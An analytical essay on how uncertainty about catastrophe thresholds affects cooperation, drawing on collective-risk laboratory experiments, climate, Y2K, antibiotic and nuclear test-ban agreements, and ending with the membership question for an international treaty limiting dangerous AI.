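In both games, every player received the same amount of money, which made a fair share easy to see. Brown and Kroll (2017), in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, tested groups with unequal wealth. They found that uncertainty lowered contributions, though these stayed surprisingly high, and that inequality did not necessarily lower them.

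In the experiment, 378 Colorado State University students in 63 groups of six played a ten-round game like Milinski's three times without communicating. In some groups everyone had $40, and in others three students had $50 and three had $30. Some groups knew that they needed to give $120 in total and faced a 50 percent risk of losing everything they had left if they fell short. For others, the probability of loss fell with every dollar given, from 100 percent if they gave nothing to zero at $120. In another version, groups were certain to lose what they had left if they missed the threshold, which was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $120.

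The last two versions are the same game in different words, because the same contributions lead to the same probability of loss in both. Theory predicts that selfish players would give about $36 in total in either. Groups with equal wealth gave $110 on average when the instructions presented $120 as a fixed target, but only $94 when they presented the threshold as unknown. (A chart caption in the article gives $88.) A quarter of the attempts reached $120 with the fixed target, and none did with the unknown threshold. Stating a target thus raised restraint even though it didn't change anyone's incentives.

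Groups facing the unknown threshold could still keep their money despite their zero success rate, because their average of $94 gave them about a 78 percent chance of being above the threshold. Groups that knew they needed $120 reached it in 60 percent of attempts and otherwise faced an even chance of loss, so they kept their money about 80 percent of the time. But the unknown threshold averaged only $60, half of the known one, so this comparison favors uncertainty more than the chip game does, where the average threshold stayed the same.

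Unequal groups gave $116 with a known threshold, compared with $113 for equal groups, and they did no worse in the other two versions. In one version they reached $120 much more often than equal groups did, though Brown and Kroll suspect this was an anomaly. The students could easily settle on a fair division, since everyone finished with $20 if the rich gave $3 a round and the poor gave $1. In other experiments with a known threshold, Tavoni and colleagues found that inequality made groups less likely to succeed, while two other teams found no significant effect.

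### When the lowest contribution decides

In all these games, a generous player can make up for a selfish one. That is impossible if the group is only as safe as its least careful member, as when a single airport with poor security lets a hijacker through. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared the two situations with 580 students in Vienna, who played a version of the chip game in groups of ten. In some groups, the total number of tokens had to reach the threshold, while in the others every student had to reach it individually.

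When the total counted, the threshold was 150 tokens, anywhere from 140 to 160, or from 100 to 200. When the lowest contribution counted, the thresholds were a tenth as large, so each student had to give 15 tokens, between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. The students first played without communicating, then played in new groups after everyone had proposed a total and pledged a contribution. The table shows the average probability that a group reached the threshold after exchanging pledges.

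| What had to reach the threshold | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributions | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| Lowest contribution | 90% | 46% | 15% |

When the lowest contribution counts, uncertainty does not tempt students to free ride. Suppose the threshold is between 10 and 20 and the other nine students give 20 each. A student who gives 19 saves €0.45 but adds a one-in-eleven risk of losing €15, which costs her €1.36 on average. Every equal contribution from 10 to 20, including the full contribution, is therefore an equilibrium.

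Yet uncertainty did the most damage here. Average contributions barely changed, but a few students gave very little, and nobody could compensate for them. With a known threshold of 15, 99 percent of students gave at least 15 tokens. With the wide range, 17 percent gave fewer than 15, and 5 percent gave nothing. If one student in twenty gives nothing, a group of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one such student, and 40 percent of the groups were certain to fail. The low contributions probably came from doubt about the other players, which grows when the group has no single number to agree on.

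When the total counted, cooperation did not collapse. All ten groups facing the 100–200 range had some chance of success, while nine of the ten groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's version had none. Carlsson and colleagues report that their students in Vienna mostly kept their pledges. They suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg's five practice rounds may have shown players how other people's contributions compared with their pledges. The students in Vienna had no practice rounds and learned nothing about the others until the end. If this explanation is right, governments that have watched one another break promises may resemble Barrett and Dannenberg's students in Magdeburg more than those in Vienna. Carlsson and colleagues say it is unclear why such a small change in the design should matter so much.

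A difference in prices explains part of the conflict. An expensive token cost €0.50 in Vienna, while an expensive chip cost €1 in Magdeburg. After the €0.05 that comes back to the giver, the net cost was €0.45 in Vienna and €0.95 in Magdeburg. The loss was €15 in both experiments, so theory predicts that cooperation can survive a range up to about 33 tokens wide in Vienna but only about 16 chips wide in Magdeburg. A range of 140–160 is 20 wide, so cooperation could survive it in Vienna but not in Magdeburg, which is what happened.

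The token price does not fully explain the results at 100–200, which lies beyond both lines. Giving did cost less in Vienna, where an expensive token brought the group €2 in expected benefits for €0.50, compared with €1 in Magdeburg. Chance may also have contributed. Carlsson and colleagues found no significant difference between the known threshold and the wide range, but with ten groups in each they could have missed a moderate one.

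Pledges raised the average chance of success in every version. With a known threshold, it rose from 30 to 90 percent when the lowest contribution counted and from 30 to 60 percent when the total counted. With the wide range, it rose less, from 2 to 15 percent and from 37 to 50 percent respectively. The students always played without pledges first, so experience could account for some of the gain, though they received no feedback in between.

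### Earlier experiments, and the results side by side

Psychologists studied unknown thresholds before most of this work. McBride reports that Wit and Wilke, and later Au, had players contribute one after another, and that both experiments found lower contributions when the threshold was more uncertain. Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling reported a similar result in an analogous experiment in which players decided at the same time. None of these experiments varied the value of the prize, so they could not show whether a more valuable prize would reverse the effect.

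*Provision of Step-Level Public Goods with Uncertain Provision Threshold and Continuous Contribution* (Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport, 2001) let players give any amount and varied the average threshold. Uncertainty raised contributions when the average was low and reduced them when it was higher, but the reduction was not statistically significant. (The 2011 working paper on ambiguity reports these two effects in reverse.) At both averages, players who faced more uncertainty expected others to give more. A model in which members cooperate predicted contributions better than one in which each member maximizes her own expected gain. Suleiman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of one another fall back on rules of fairness.

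The table below lists the experiments with enough reported detail to compare. The fourth column divides what a player loses in a disaster by the net cost of one more unit of restraint. In the games where players lose their remaining money, they have less to lose as they give more, so the figure assumes a player has given half of her starting money. In theory, full restraint can hold if the number of possible thresholds is no larger than this ratio.

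When the total decided the outcome, average restraint held or rose in every version that met this condition. In the versions that did not, the effect of uncertainty ranged from almost nothing in Vienna to a halving of restraint in Magdeburg. The theory has therefore predicted when restraint can survive more reliably than how far it falls. It also does not predict the failures that occur when the lowest contribution decides the outcome.

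| Experiment | Group size | Possible thresholds | Stake ÷ cost of one unit | Communication | Known threshold → uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBride, small prize | 5 | 1–5 participants | 3 | None | 2.67 → 2.30 joiners |
| McBride, large prize | 5 | 1–5 participants | 6 | None | 3.43 → 3.56 joiners |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | 145–155 chips | 16 | Proposals and pledges | 151 → 154 chips |
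| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | 140–160 chips | 16 | Proposals and pledges | 151 → 117 chips |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | 100–200 chips | 16 | Proposals and pledges | 151 → 77 chips |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, even odds | 6 | €0–240 | 18 | Proposals | €121 → €101 |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, unknown odds | 6 | €0–240 | 18 | Proposals | €121 → €83 |
| Brown and Kroll, equal wealth | 6 | $0–120 | 20 | None | $113 → $94 |
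| Carlsson and colleagues, total counts | 10 | 140–160 tokens | 33 | Proposals and pledges | 60% → 74% success |
| Carlsson and colleagues, total counts | 10 | 100–200 tokens | 33 | Proposals and pledges | 60% → 50% success |
| Carlsson and colleagues, lowest counts | 10 | 10–20 tokens each | 33 | Proposals and pledges | 90% → 15% success |

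## Experiments in which the uncertainty is reduced

If uncertainty about the threshold makes restraint collapse, reducing that uncertainty might restore restraint. Climate scientists hope to reduce it with early-warning signals, which are measurable changes showing that a system is close to a tipping point, beyond which it shifts into a different state. One such signal is critical slowing down, in which a system that is losing stability takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

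In theory, better knowledge helps only if it narrows the range past the dividing line, which in the chip game is a width of about 16 chips. Shrinking the range there from 100 chips to 20 would remove four fifths of the uncertainty but still give players no selfish reason to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg's results roughly fit this prediction, but each of their groups faced a single range throughout. Real warnings arrive after a period of uncertainty, when the parties may already have settled into doing little.

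### A warning halfway through

Mark Hurlstone, Ben White and Ben Newell tested such a warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in 40 groups of six, to play the ten-round game that Dannenberg and colleagues had used. Each player had $40, and groups that missed the threshold faced the same 90 percent loss. Before the first and sixth rounds, players exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges.

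Ten groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole amount from $0 to $240. Ten of these groups learned nothing more. Before the sixth round, the experimenters unexpectedly told another ten that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and told the last ten that it lay between $108 and $132.

| What the groups knew about the threshold | Mean total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
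|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The figures in the last column depend on the range each group faced at the end, so a warning can lower them without changing what anyone does. A group that gives $100 has a 42 percent chance of escaping if the threshold can be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only a 22 percent chance if it lies between $84 and $156. The 38 percent in the third row therefore doesn't show that the wide warning did harm. The warning did little good either, since groups that received it did not give significantly more in the second half than groups that received no warning.

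The narrow warning changed behavior. Contributions peaked in the sixth round, and over the second half these groups gave significantly more than the unwarned groups and about as much as groups that had always known the threshold. The evidence that they were safer is weaker, because a gap as large as seven groups against three would arise about 18 percent of the time even if the narrow warning made no difference. These groups had also been giving slightly more than the other uncertain groups before the warning arrived, so the warning may not explain the whole difference in totals.

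Hurlstone, White and Newell were troubled that only two of the ten groups reached $132, which would have made them completely safe. An equal share of that total was $22, only $2 more than an equal share of $120. But self-interest is enough to explain the shortfall. If all six players give $22, each keeps $18 for certain. A player who gives $20 instead has about a 92 percent chance of keeping $20 and otherwise keeps $2, an average of about $18.50. In their model, the selfish equilibrium is about $125, almost exactly what the groups gave.

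The same model predicts no sudden jump in this game. Selfish players would give $11 in total with the original range, $99 with the wide warning and $125 with the narrow one, and each dollar cut from both ends of the range raises the total by about a dollar. Unlike in the chip game, disaster takes a share of whatever a player has left. If disaster is likely, she will probably lose most of her money anyway, so giving some of it away costs her little, whereas an expensive chip costs the same however likely disaster is.

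The experiment also doesn't support a general rule about how precise a warning must be. Hurlstone, White and Newell suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30 and 10 percent of the threshold. Their narrow warning came within 10 percent of the threshold on either side, and contributions rose. Barrett and Dannenberg's 140–160 range was within 7 percent of its midpoint, but cooperation collapsed. The precision required depends on what the players stand to lose and what restraint costs them.

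### A threshold closer than expected

These warnings left the average threshold at $120. A real warning might instead show that danger is closer than anyone thought and that more restraint is needed. For example, countries aiming to stay below 2 degrees of warming might learn that the threshold is nearer 1.5. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested this kind of shift with 750 people recruited online in the United Kingdom. Their average age was about 40, and they were a more varied group than the students in most earlier experiments.

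Each of the six versions had 25 groups of five players. Each player started with 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and the other rules were much the same as before. Four versions kept the same threshold information throughout. In the other two, groups first learned that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165 in one version, and between 145 and 155 in the other. The average threshold thus rose from half of the group's tokens to three quarters.

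| What the groups knew about the threshold | Median total | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 108 | 100% | not reported |
| 50–150 throughout | 114 | 80% | not reported |
| 150 throughout | 152 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 throughout | 142 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 140 | 96% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 148 | 100% | 36% |

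(The manuscript gives 90 percent instead of 96 in the fifth row, but that is impossible with 25 groups, and its significance test matches 24 successes.)

Both warnings raised contributions well above those of groups that faced a threshold range of 50–150 throughout. Warned groups gave about as much as, but not significantly more than, groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Most warned groups still gave less than 150 tokens, and a small shortfall mattered a great deal once the range was narrow. A group that gave 140 tokens would have met only 6 of the 31 possible thresholds between 135 and 165.

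Every group succeeded when the threshold was known to be 100, but more than a third failed when it was known to be 150. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not secure cooperation when the threshold is high. Groups may have failed more often at 150 partly because a higher threshold requires more trust. If the ten rounds are treated as one decision, a player who gives her equal share of 150 keeps 10 tokens if the others do the same and 1 if they give little. If she gives nothing, she keeps 4 either way. She should give only if she thinks the chance that the others will do their part is more than one third, compared with 11 percent when the threshold is 100.

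At the lower threshold, uncertainty did not reduce contributions. Most earlier experiments found that it did, and Hurlstone and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower range. The best total for a group facing a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens was about 119, more than the 100 needed when the threshold was known, so groups that cooperated had a reason to give more under uncertainty.

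Players' proposals and pledges predicted their group's final total when made halfway through the game, but not when made at the start. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should submit new climate pledges when a warning arrives. The evidence for this is thin. The later pledges covered all ten rounds, and players made them after seeing five rounds of contributions, so these pledges would have been better predictors even if they had influenced nobody.

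### False, late and discouraging warnings

The players could trust the warnings completely because the experimenters set the thresholds, but real warnings can be wrong. *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026) cautions that methods based on critical slowing down are prone to false alarms, since random disturbances unrelated to tipping can produce the same pattern.

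The chip game shows how much such doubts could matter. Suppose scientists narrow the range from 100–200 to 145–155, but the players think the warning may be mistaken, in which case the original range still holds. If the group has given 155 chips, withholding an expensive chip saves a player €0.95 but adds an expected loss of €1.50 if the warning is right and €0.15 if it is mistaken, so she contributes the chip only if she thinks the warning is at least 59 percent likely to be right. Moderate doubt about a precise warning can therefore remove its whole benefit.

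People may also create this uncertainty deliberately. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that research can reduce, at a cost, from uncertainty that misinformation creates, and suggests that the second kind may be the more pressing problem.

Even a correct signal may show only that a system is becoming less stable. The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) summarizes a review in *Nature Geoscience* which found that the Greenland ice sheet, the main Atlantic ocean circulation, the South American monsoon and the Amazon rainforest have all lost stability in recent decades. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show how much warming each system can withstand, which a player in a threshold game needs to know.

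Warnings may also come too late. Scientists learn most about a threshold when it is close, and there may then be little time left to act. The design of the 2026 experiment created a similar problem. A group following the best joint plan for a threshold of 50–150 would have given about 60 tokens by the halfway point. Its five members could then add at most 100 more, so they could not reach the 165 tokens needed for complete safety under the less precise warning. To reach 150, they would have had to give 90 of those 100 tokens.

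Making groups act sooner might help. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and two colleagues, groups that had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one. But the final threshold was known, so the result may not carry over to an uncertain one.

Finally, participants can learn from a warning that restraint is not worthwhile. In the 2026 game, if the threshold was 180 tokens, a player who gave an equal share would keep 4 tokens, the same amount she would have left after a disaster if she gave nothing. Above 180, the group would do better to accept the disaster, even if its members trusted one another completely. News that a threshold has already been crossed has a similar effect, because restraint can no longer prevent that disaster, though it may still prevent others.

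### Whether tipping points motivate action

Some researchers doubt that governments should rely on thresholds to motivate restraint. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that talk of tipping points creates urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. They cite research suggesting that people act in advance mainly on threats that seem fairly certain and close, while climate tipping points are uncertain and abstract. They think heat waves and floods are more likely to lead to new policies.

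They also worry about credibility. Many people treat 1.5 degrees as a physical tipping point, although it is a target that governments negotiated. If the world passes it and no obvious catastrophe follows, the public may take later warnings less seriously. In a threshold game, that would weaken restraint in the same way as a known rate of false alarms would.

Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested directly whether talk of tipping points leads to action. One survey found that the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about whether society could respond effectively. In another study, researchers randomly gave people information about either gradual climate change or tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or in their beliefs about whether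 action would work.

The laboratory experiments support part of this critique. Players usually showed far less restraint when the threshold was very uncertain than when it was known. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players still gave more with an uncertain threshold than with none, although the larger stakes may explain the difference. Precise warnings also raised contributions in both experiments by Hurlstone, White and Newell. Kopp and colleagues themselves accept that a precisely known threshold might justify great effort.

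The disagreement is therefore largely about whether climate thresholds can ever be known that precisely. Kopp and colleagues cite an estimate that the Atlantic circulation could collapse at anywhere from 1.4 to 8 degrees of warming. In at least some climate models, the same emissions only sometimes lead to collapse. If the real ocean behaves like that, there is no exact threshold to find, and more research cannot give countries the incentives that come with one.

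The experiments cannot settle whether talk of tipping points persuades the public. The players had to answer questions about the rules before they started and stood to lose their own money within the hour, whereas citizens and governments hear about distant dangers from sources they may not trust. Brown and Kroll's experiment comes closer to testing the effect of wording, because naming a fixed target raised contributions without changing anyone's incentives. That suggests a role for negotiated targets even where scientists cannot locate a threshold. Kopp and colleagues also think precise policy targets are useful milestones, as long as nobody presents them as thresholds for catastrophe.

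## Evidence from real agreements

In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) extends his argument from models to historical cases in which governments faced shared dangers and knew more about some thresholds than others. He argues that countries only have to coordinate when uncertainty about the threshold is small, which they do very well, but have to enforce an agreement when it is large, which they do very badly. Enforcement requires them to give up some sovereignty, and he finds that they have been unwilling to do that before living through a catastrophe.

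Barrett applies this reasoning mainly to climate change, but also to the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control. A case supports his claim only if the parties acted as they did because of what they knew about the threshold, rather than because of some other feature of the danger.

### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000 they might have treated the new year as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail, that bank records would disappear along with everyone's savings and debts, and that planes might fail in flight. Only the size of the damage was uncertain, and players in the chip game still cooperated under that kind of uncertainty.

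Governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for the year 2000 computer problem, according to Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2017). Between November 1997 and April 1998, managers at international banks set up a joint project called Global 2000. *Y2K* (2017), a case study based on interviews with participants, describes how they monitored organizations they were suspicious of and took their concerns to regulators. Bosch (2017) notes that countries worked together on the problem despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir, which might otherwise have ruled out such cooperation. Only minor failures occurred when the date changed to 2000.

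This fits Barrett's claim, but knowing the date is different from knowing a threshold in the sense of his models. Everyone knew when the repairs had to be finished, but not how many organizations had to make them for the rest to be safe. A company that fixed its payroll system also got most of the benefit itself, since its own computers would have been the first to fail. Much of the work would probably have gone ahead without any international agreement.

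It is also unclear how much danger there was. Quiggin concludes that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or misdirected, and countries such as South Korea and Russia did little and suffered no great harm. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* attributes this to software companies distributing their fixes worldwide, so that the countries that prepared also protected those that did not. It adds that code reviews had shown the damage would otherwise have been much worse. If Quiggin is right, there was little to avert, but if The Conversation is right, some countries free rode on the repairs of others and the effort succeeded anyway, so their participation was redundant.

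### Climate targets from Copenhagen to Paris

In the Framework Convention of 1992, countries agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not name the level. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 degrees Celsius, as Barrett pointed out in a 2012 lecture. Negotiators had good reason to want the number to come from science, since countries cannot renegotiate a physical threshold as they can a limit chosen by diplomats. But scientists had not identified a single temperature at which warming became dangerous. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries kept the goal of staying well below 2 degrees and added that they would try for 1.5.

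The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on how far national pledges fall short of these goals. The table compares the cuts in global emissions, relative to 2025, in its October 2026 report. The figures come from the executive summary, as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In the most ambitious path still available, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 degrees and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 by 2100.

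| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts if countries carry out their pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cuts needed to stay below 2 degrees | 11% | 24% |
| Cuts needed to return to 1.5 degrees by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Even if countries met all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2-degree path and 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5-degree path. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The 1.5-degree gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the path UNEP used a year earlier. UNEP has since replaced that path, which assumed cuts from 2020 that did not happen. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP now considers a temporary breach of 1.5 degrees inevitable.

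Barrett had predicted this sort of record in a 2012 talk, summarized in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012). He said that an uncertain threshold gives states reason to aim for a target weaker than the best one, to pledge less than that target requires, and then to do less than they pledged. The prediction about pledges fits well. The prediction about targets fits less well, because countries tightened theirs in Paris, though a stricter target requires no action until countries have to meet it.

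Governments fall short of their pledges by less than the laboratory results suggest. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's estimates that warming by 2100 will be 2.8 degrees under current policies and 2.6 degrees if countries carry out their pledges. Players in the chip game promised nearly enough and gave about half of what they promised, whereas governments promised far too little and are on course to do slightly less. Governments' longer-term promises look more like the players' pledges. If countries also met their net-zero targets, most of which fall due around mid-century, warming would reach about 2.1 degrees.

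The gap between pledges and policies has also narrowed, but mainly because the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement and UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculation. Apart from that change, there was little progress. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, said the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions had made the outlook worse than a year earlier.

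Threshold uncertainty may have contributed to these failures, but other features of climate change would have made cooperation hard anyway. Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, explain the failures with a model in which each country's policies harm other countries and today's generation harms later ones. Governments that care mainly about living voters would cut emissions too little even if they knew exactly where the threshold was and trusted one another completely. Restraint is also expensive. The 1.5-degree path requires global emissions to fall by 5.7 percent a year for a decade. In Barrett's own model, a known threshold helps only when the benefits of avoiding catastrophe are high relative to the costs.

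Countries have also shown some restraint, just as players facing an uncertain threshold still gave something. Emissions growth slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year afterward. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion. But solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and a country that installs solar panels because they are cheap is not showing restraint.

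### Drug resistance and nuclear arms control

Every use of an antibiotic favors bacteria that can survive it, and resistant strains cross borders. Nobody has established how much the world could use before the drugs stop working, so on Barrett's account restraint should be weak, and it mostly has been. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a goal of reducing deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 percent by 2030, but countries did not accept binding limits on their own antibiotic use.

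This outcome is weak evidence that uncertainty is to blame. If antibiotic resistance grows steadily with use, there may be no threshold to be uncertain about, and the theory predicts the same weak incentive in that case. A dose also benefits the patient at once, while its harm spreads over many people later. In poor countries, many patients die because they cannot get antibiotics, so reducing use is not the right aim everywhere.

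Nuclear testing is harder to reconcile with the claim. No physical threshold marks how many tests are too many, but governments have set their own limits. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, and in a 1974 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union gave up tests of 150 kilotons or more, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1992 the United States stopped full-scale testing on its own. The treaty that would ban all tests has never taken effect, yet testing has almost ceased. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), there have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades.

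One possible reason is that governments fear one another's response. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in 2026 that any new test could provoke others and start an arms race. A government that believes its own test would end everyone's restraint is pivotal, like a player who knows the threshold. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the moratorium survived tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Perhaps only a test by one of the largest powers would end it, but nobody knows.

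The countries that matter most may also give up little by not testing. The United States and Russia carried out most of the 2,000 nuclear tests and still have the data, and they can study their weapons with computer simulations. But their restraint is not secure. In late 2025, both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny.

### Comparing unlike cases

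Each organization could fix the millennium bug once, mostly for its own benefit, while limiting climate change takes decades of sacrifice, mostly for the benefit of others. Limiting antibiotic use depends on millions of doctors, farmers and patients, while only a handful of governments can test a nuclear weapon. Any of these differences could explain why restraint held in one case and not in another, and there has been no second climate negotiation with a known threshold to compare with the first.

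Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand. Governments are guessing at the range of possible thresholds, the loss from disaster and the cost of further restraint. Without an independent measure, researchers may infer that the uncertainty was small because countries cooperated, or large because they did not.

Hindsight also makes the historical cases hard to interpret. People usually learn where a threshold was by crossing it. If they stay clear of it, they may never know how close they came, which is why experts still disagree about the millennium bug. Similarly, it is easy to believe that one test by a great power would end the moratorium when we already know that it has lasted thirty years. The historical record therefore gives Barrett's claim some support, but the experiments are better evidence that uncertainty itself causes restraint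 to collapse.

### Treaties that write a number into law

Negotiators can set a legal threshold even when the natural threshold is unknown. An entry-into-force rule makes a treaty binding only once a stated number or list of states has ratified it, meaning formally accepted it as law. A state that ratifies early therefore does not risk being bound alone.

In the five-player game, with a cost of 3, a stake of 10 and a threshold equally likely to be any number from one to five, nobody joins without a treaty. Suppose the players can sign a treaty that binds only if enough of them sign, that nobody holds back unless it binds, and that signatories keep their word once it does.

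| Signatures required | Players who sign | Chance of success | Average gain of a signatory | Average gain of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 7 | none outside |

The treaty now depends on each signatory, although she still does not know whether the success of the effort does. If three signatures are required and one of the three signatories withdraws, all restraint ends and she gets 0 instead of 3. A fourth player has no reason to sign, because she would give up 3 to gain 2. The number in the clause therefore determines how many join, whether or not that many are enough for the effort to succeed. If the negotiators choose three, the treaty takes effect but the effort still fails 40 percent of the time.

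Requiring all five signatures may not work, because players may not believe that the others would abandon the effort if one refused. The other four could write a new treaty that requires only four signatures, which would give them 5 each instead of nothing. The player who refused would then get 8, more than the 7 she would have had by signing, so every player who expects this has a reason to refuse.

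The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has one of the strictest rules of this kind. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a named list have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program, these are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty.

As of September 2026, nine of the 44 had not ratified or had withdrawn their ratification. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the position of the United States, according to the Arms Control Association. Reaching Critical Will counts eight because it leaves out Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. President Obama promised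 in 2009 to seek its approval again but never did.

A list of this kind gives every named state a veto. If each of 44 states were 95 percent likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10 percent. The veto also weakens the incentive to ratify once several states are holding out, because none of the nine could bring the treaty into force by ratifying alone. Tonga's ratification in 2026 raised the number of parties to 179 but brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not on the list.

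The nine also lose little by waiting, since most other countries refrain from testing anyway. A text for a 2025 conference on bringing the treaty into force, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), calls on states to keep their moratoria but stresses that these lack the treaty's permanent and legally binding effect. It also expresses regret that the nuclear powers yet to ratify had made no tangible progress since 2023.

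The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a more flexible rule. Under the text kept by the United Nations, it would take effect 90 days after at least 55 parties to the Framework Convention had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together accounted for at least 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Paris Agreement instead required 55 parties with 55 percent of global emissions, according to Lewik's *Total global greenhouse gas emissions*.

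The Kyoto Protocol gave no state a formal veto, but Russia acquired one in practice when the United States, with about 36 percent of the industrialized countries' 1990 emissions, declined to ratify. The protocol required ratification by countries with at least 55 percent of those emissions, which the others could then reach only with Russia, which had about 17 percent. Iceland was the 55th state to ratify and Russia later met the emissions condition, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. The protocol took effect on February 16, 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, and 192 parties eventually joined.

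The Kyoto Protocol's two conditions for entry into force had nothing to do with how much restraint the climate required. Countries met both and the treaty took effect, but global emissions kept rising. The conditions also could not keep members in, and Canada left in December 2012. In the five-player example, if all five have signed and a departure does not release the rest, a player who leaves saves 3 and gives up a gain of only 2. A treaty under an unknown threshold may therefore enter into force and still not be self-enforcing. Where thresholds stay uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, such as the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with countries outside it. *Earth stewardship* credits that threat with part of the protocol's success in protecting the ozone layer.

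## Which states, and how much restraint, an AI agreement would need

Negotiators of an agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to decide which states must join and how much each must give up, as the drafters of the test-ban treaty and the Kyoto Protocol did. Both decisions depend on things nobody has measured: which states could build dangerous AI, how soon states outside the agreement would catch up with its members, and how far the members would have to limit computing power, research or deployment.

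Most proposals aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. Companies train AI models by adjusting them to fit data, which takes large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The most capable models at any given time are called the frontier.

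### Two states, thirty-three or all of them

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt must extend to all countries, because if only the cautious ones stop, the others will carry on. The United States and China would begin without waiting for everyone to sign, as the first members of an executive council that could later expand. Other states that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

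Under this plan, agreement between as few as two states could be enough, provided those two can bring in or suppress the rest. If they cannot, every state able to do the work must agree. Scher and colleagues believe a strongly motivated coalition could manage it, but acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is mainly about how an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, which makes 33 states. He expects them to press other states to join because the danger threatens all of humanity, and he thinks every state that could host frontier development would probably join. He still plans for a less favorable case in which some states with much weaker AI industries stay out.

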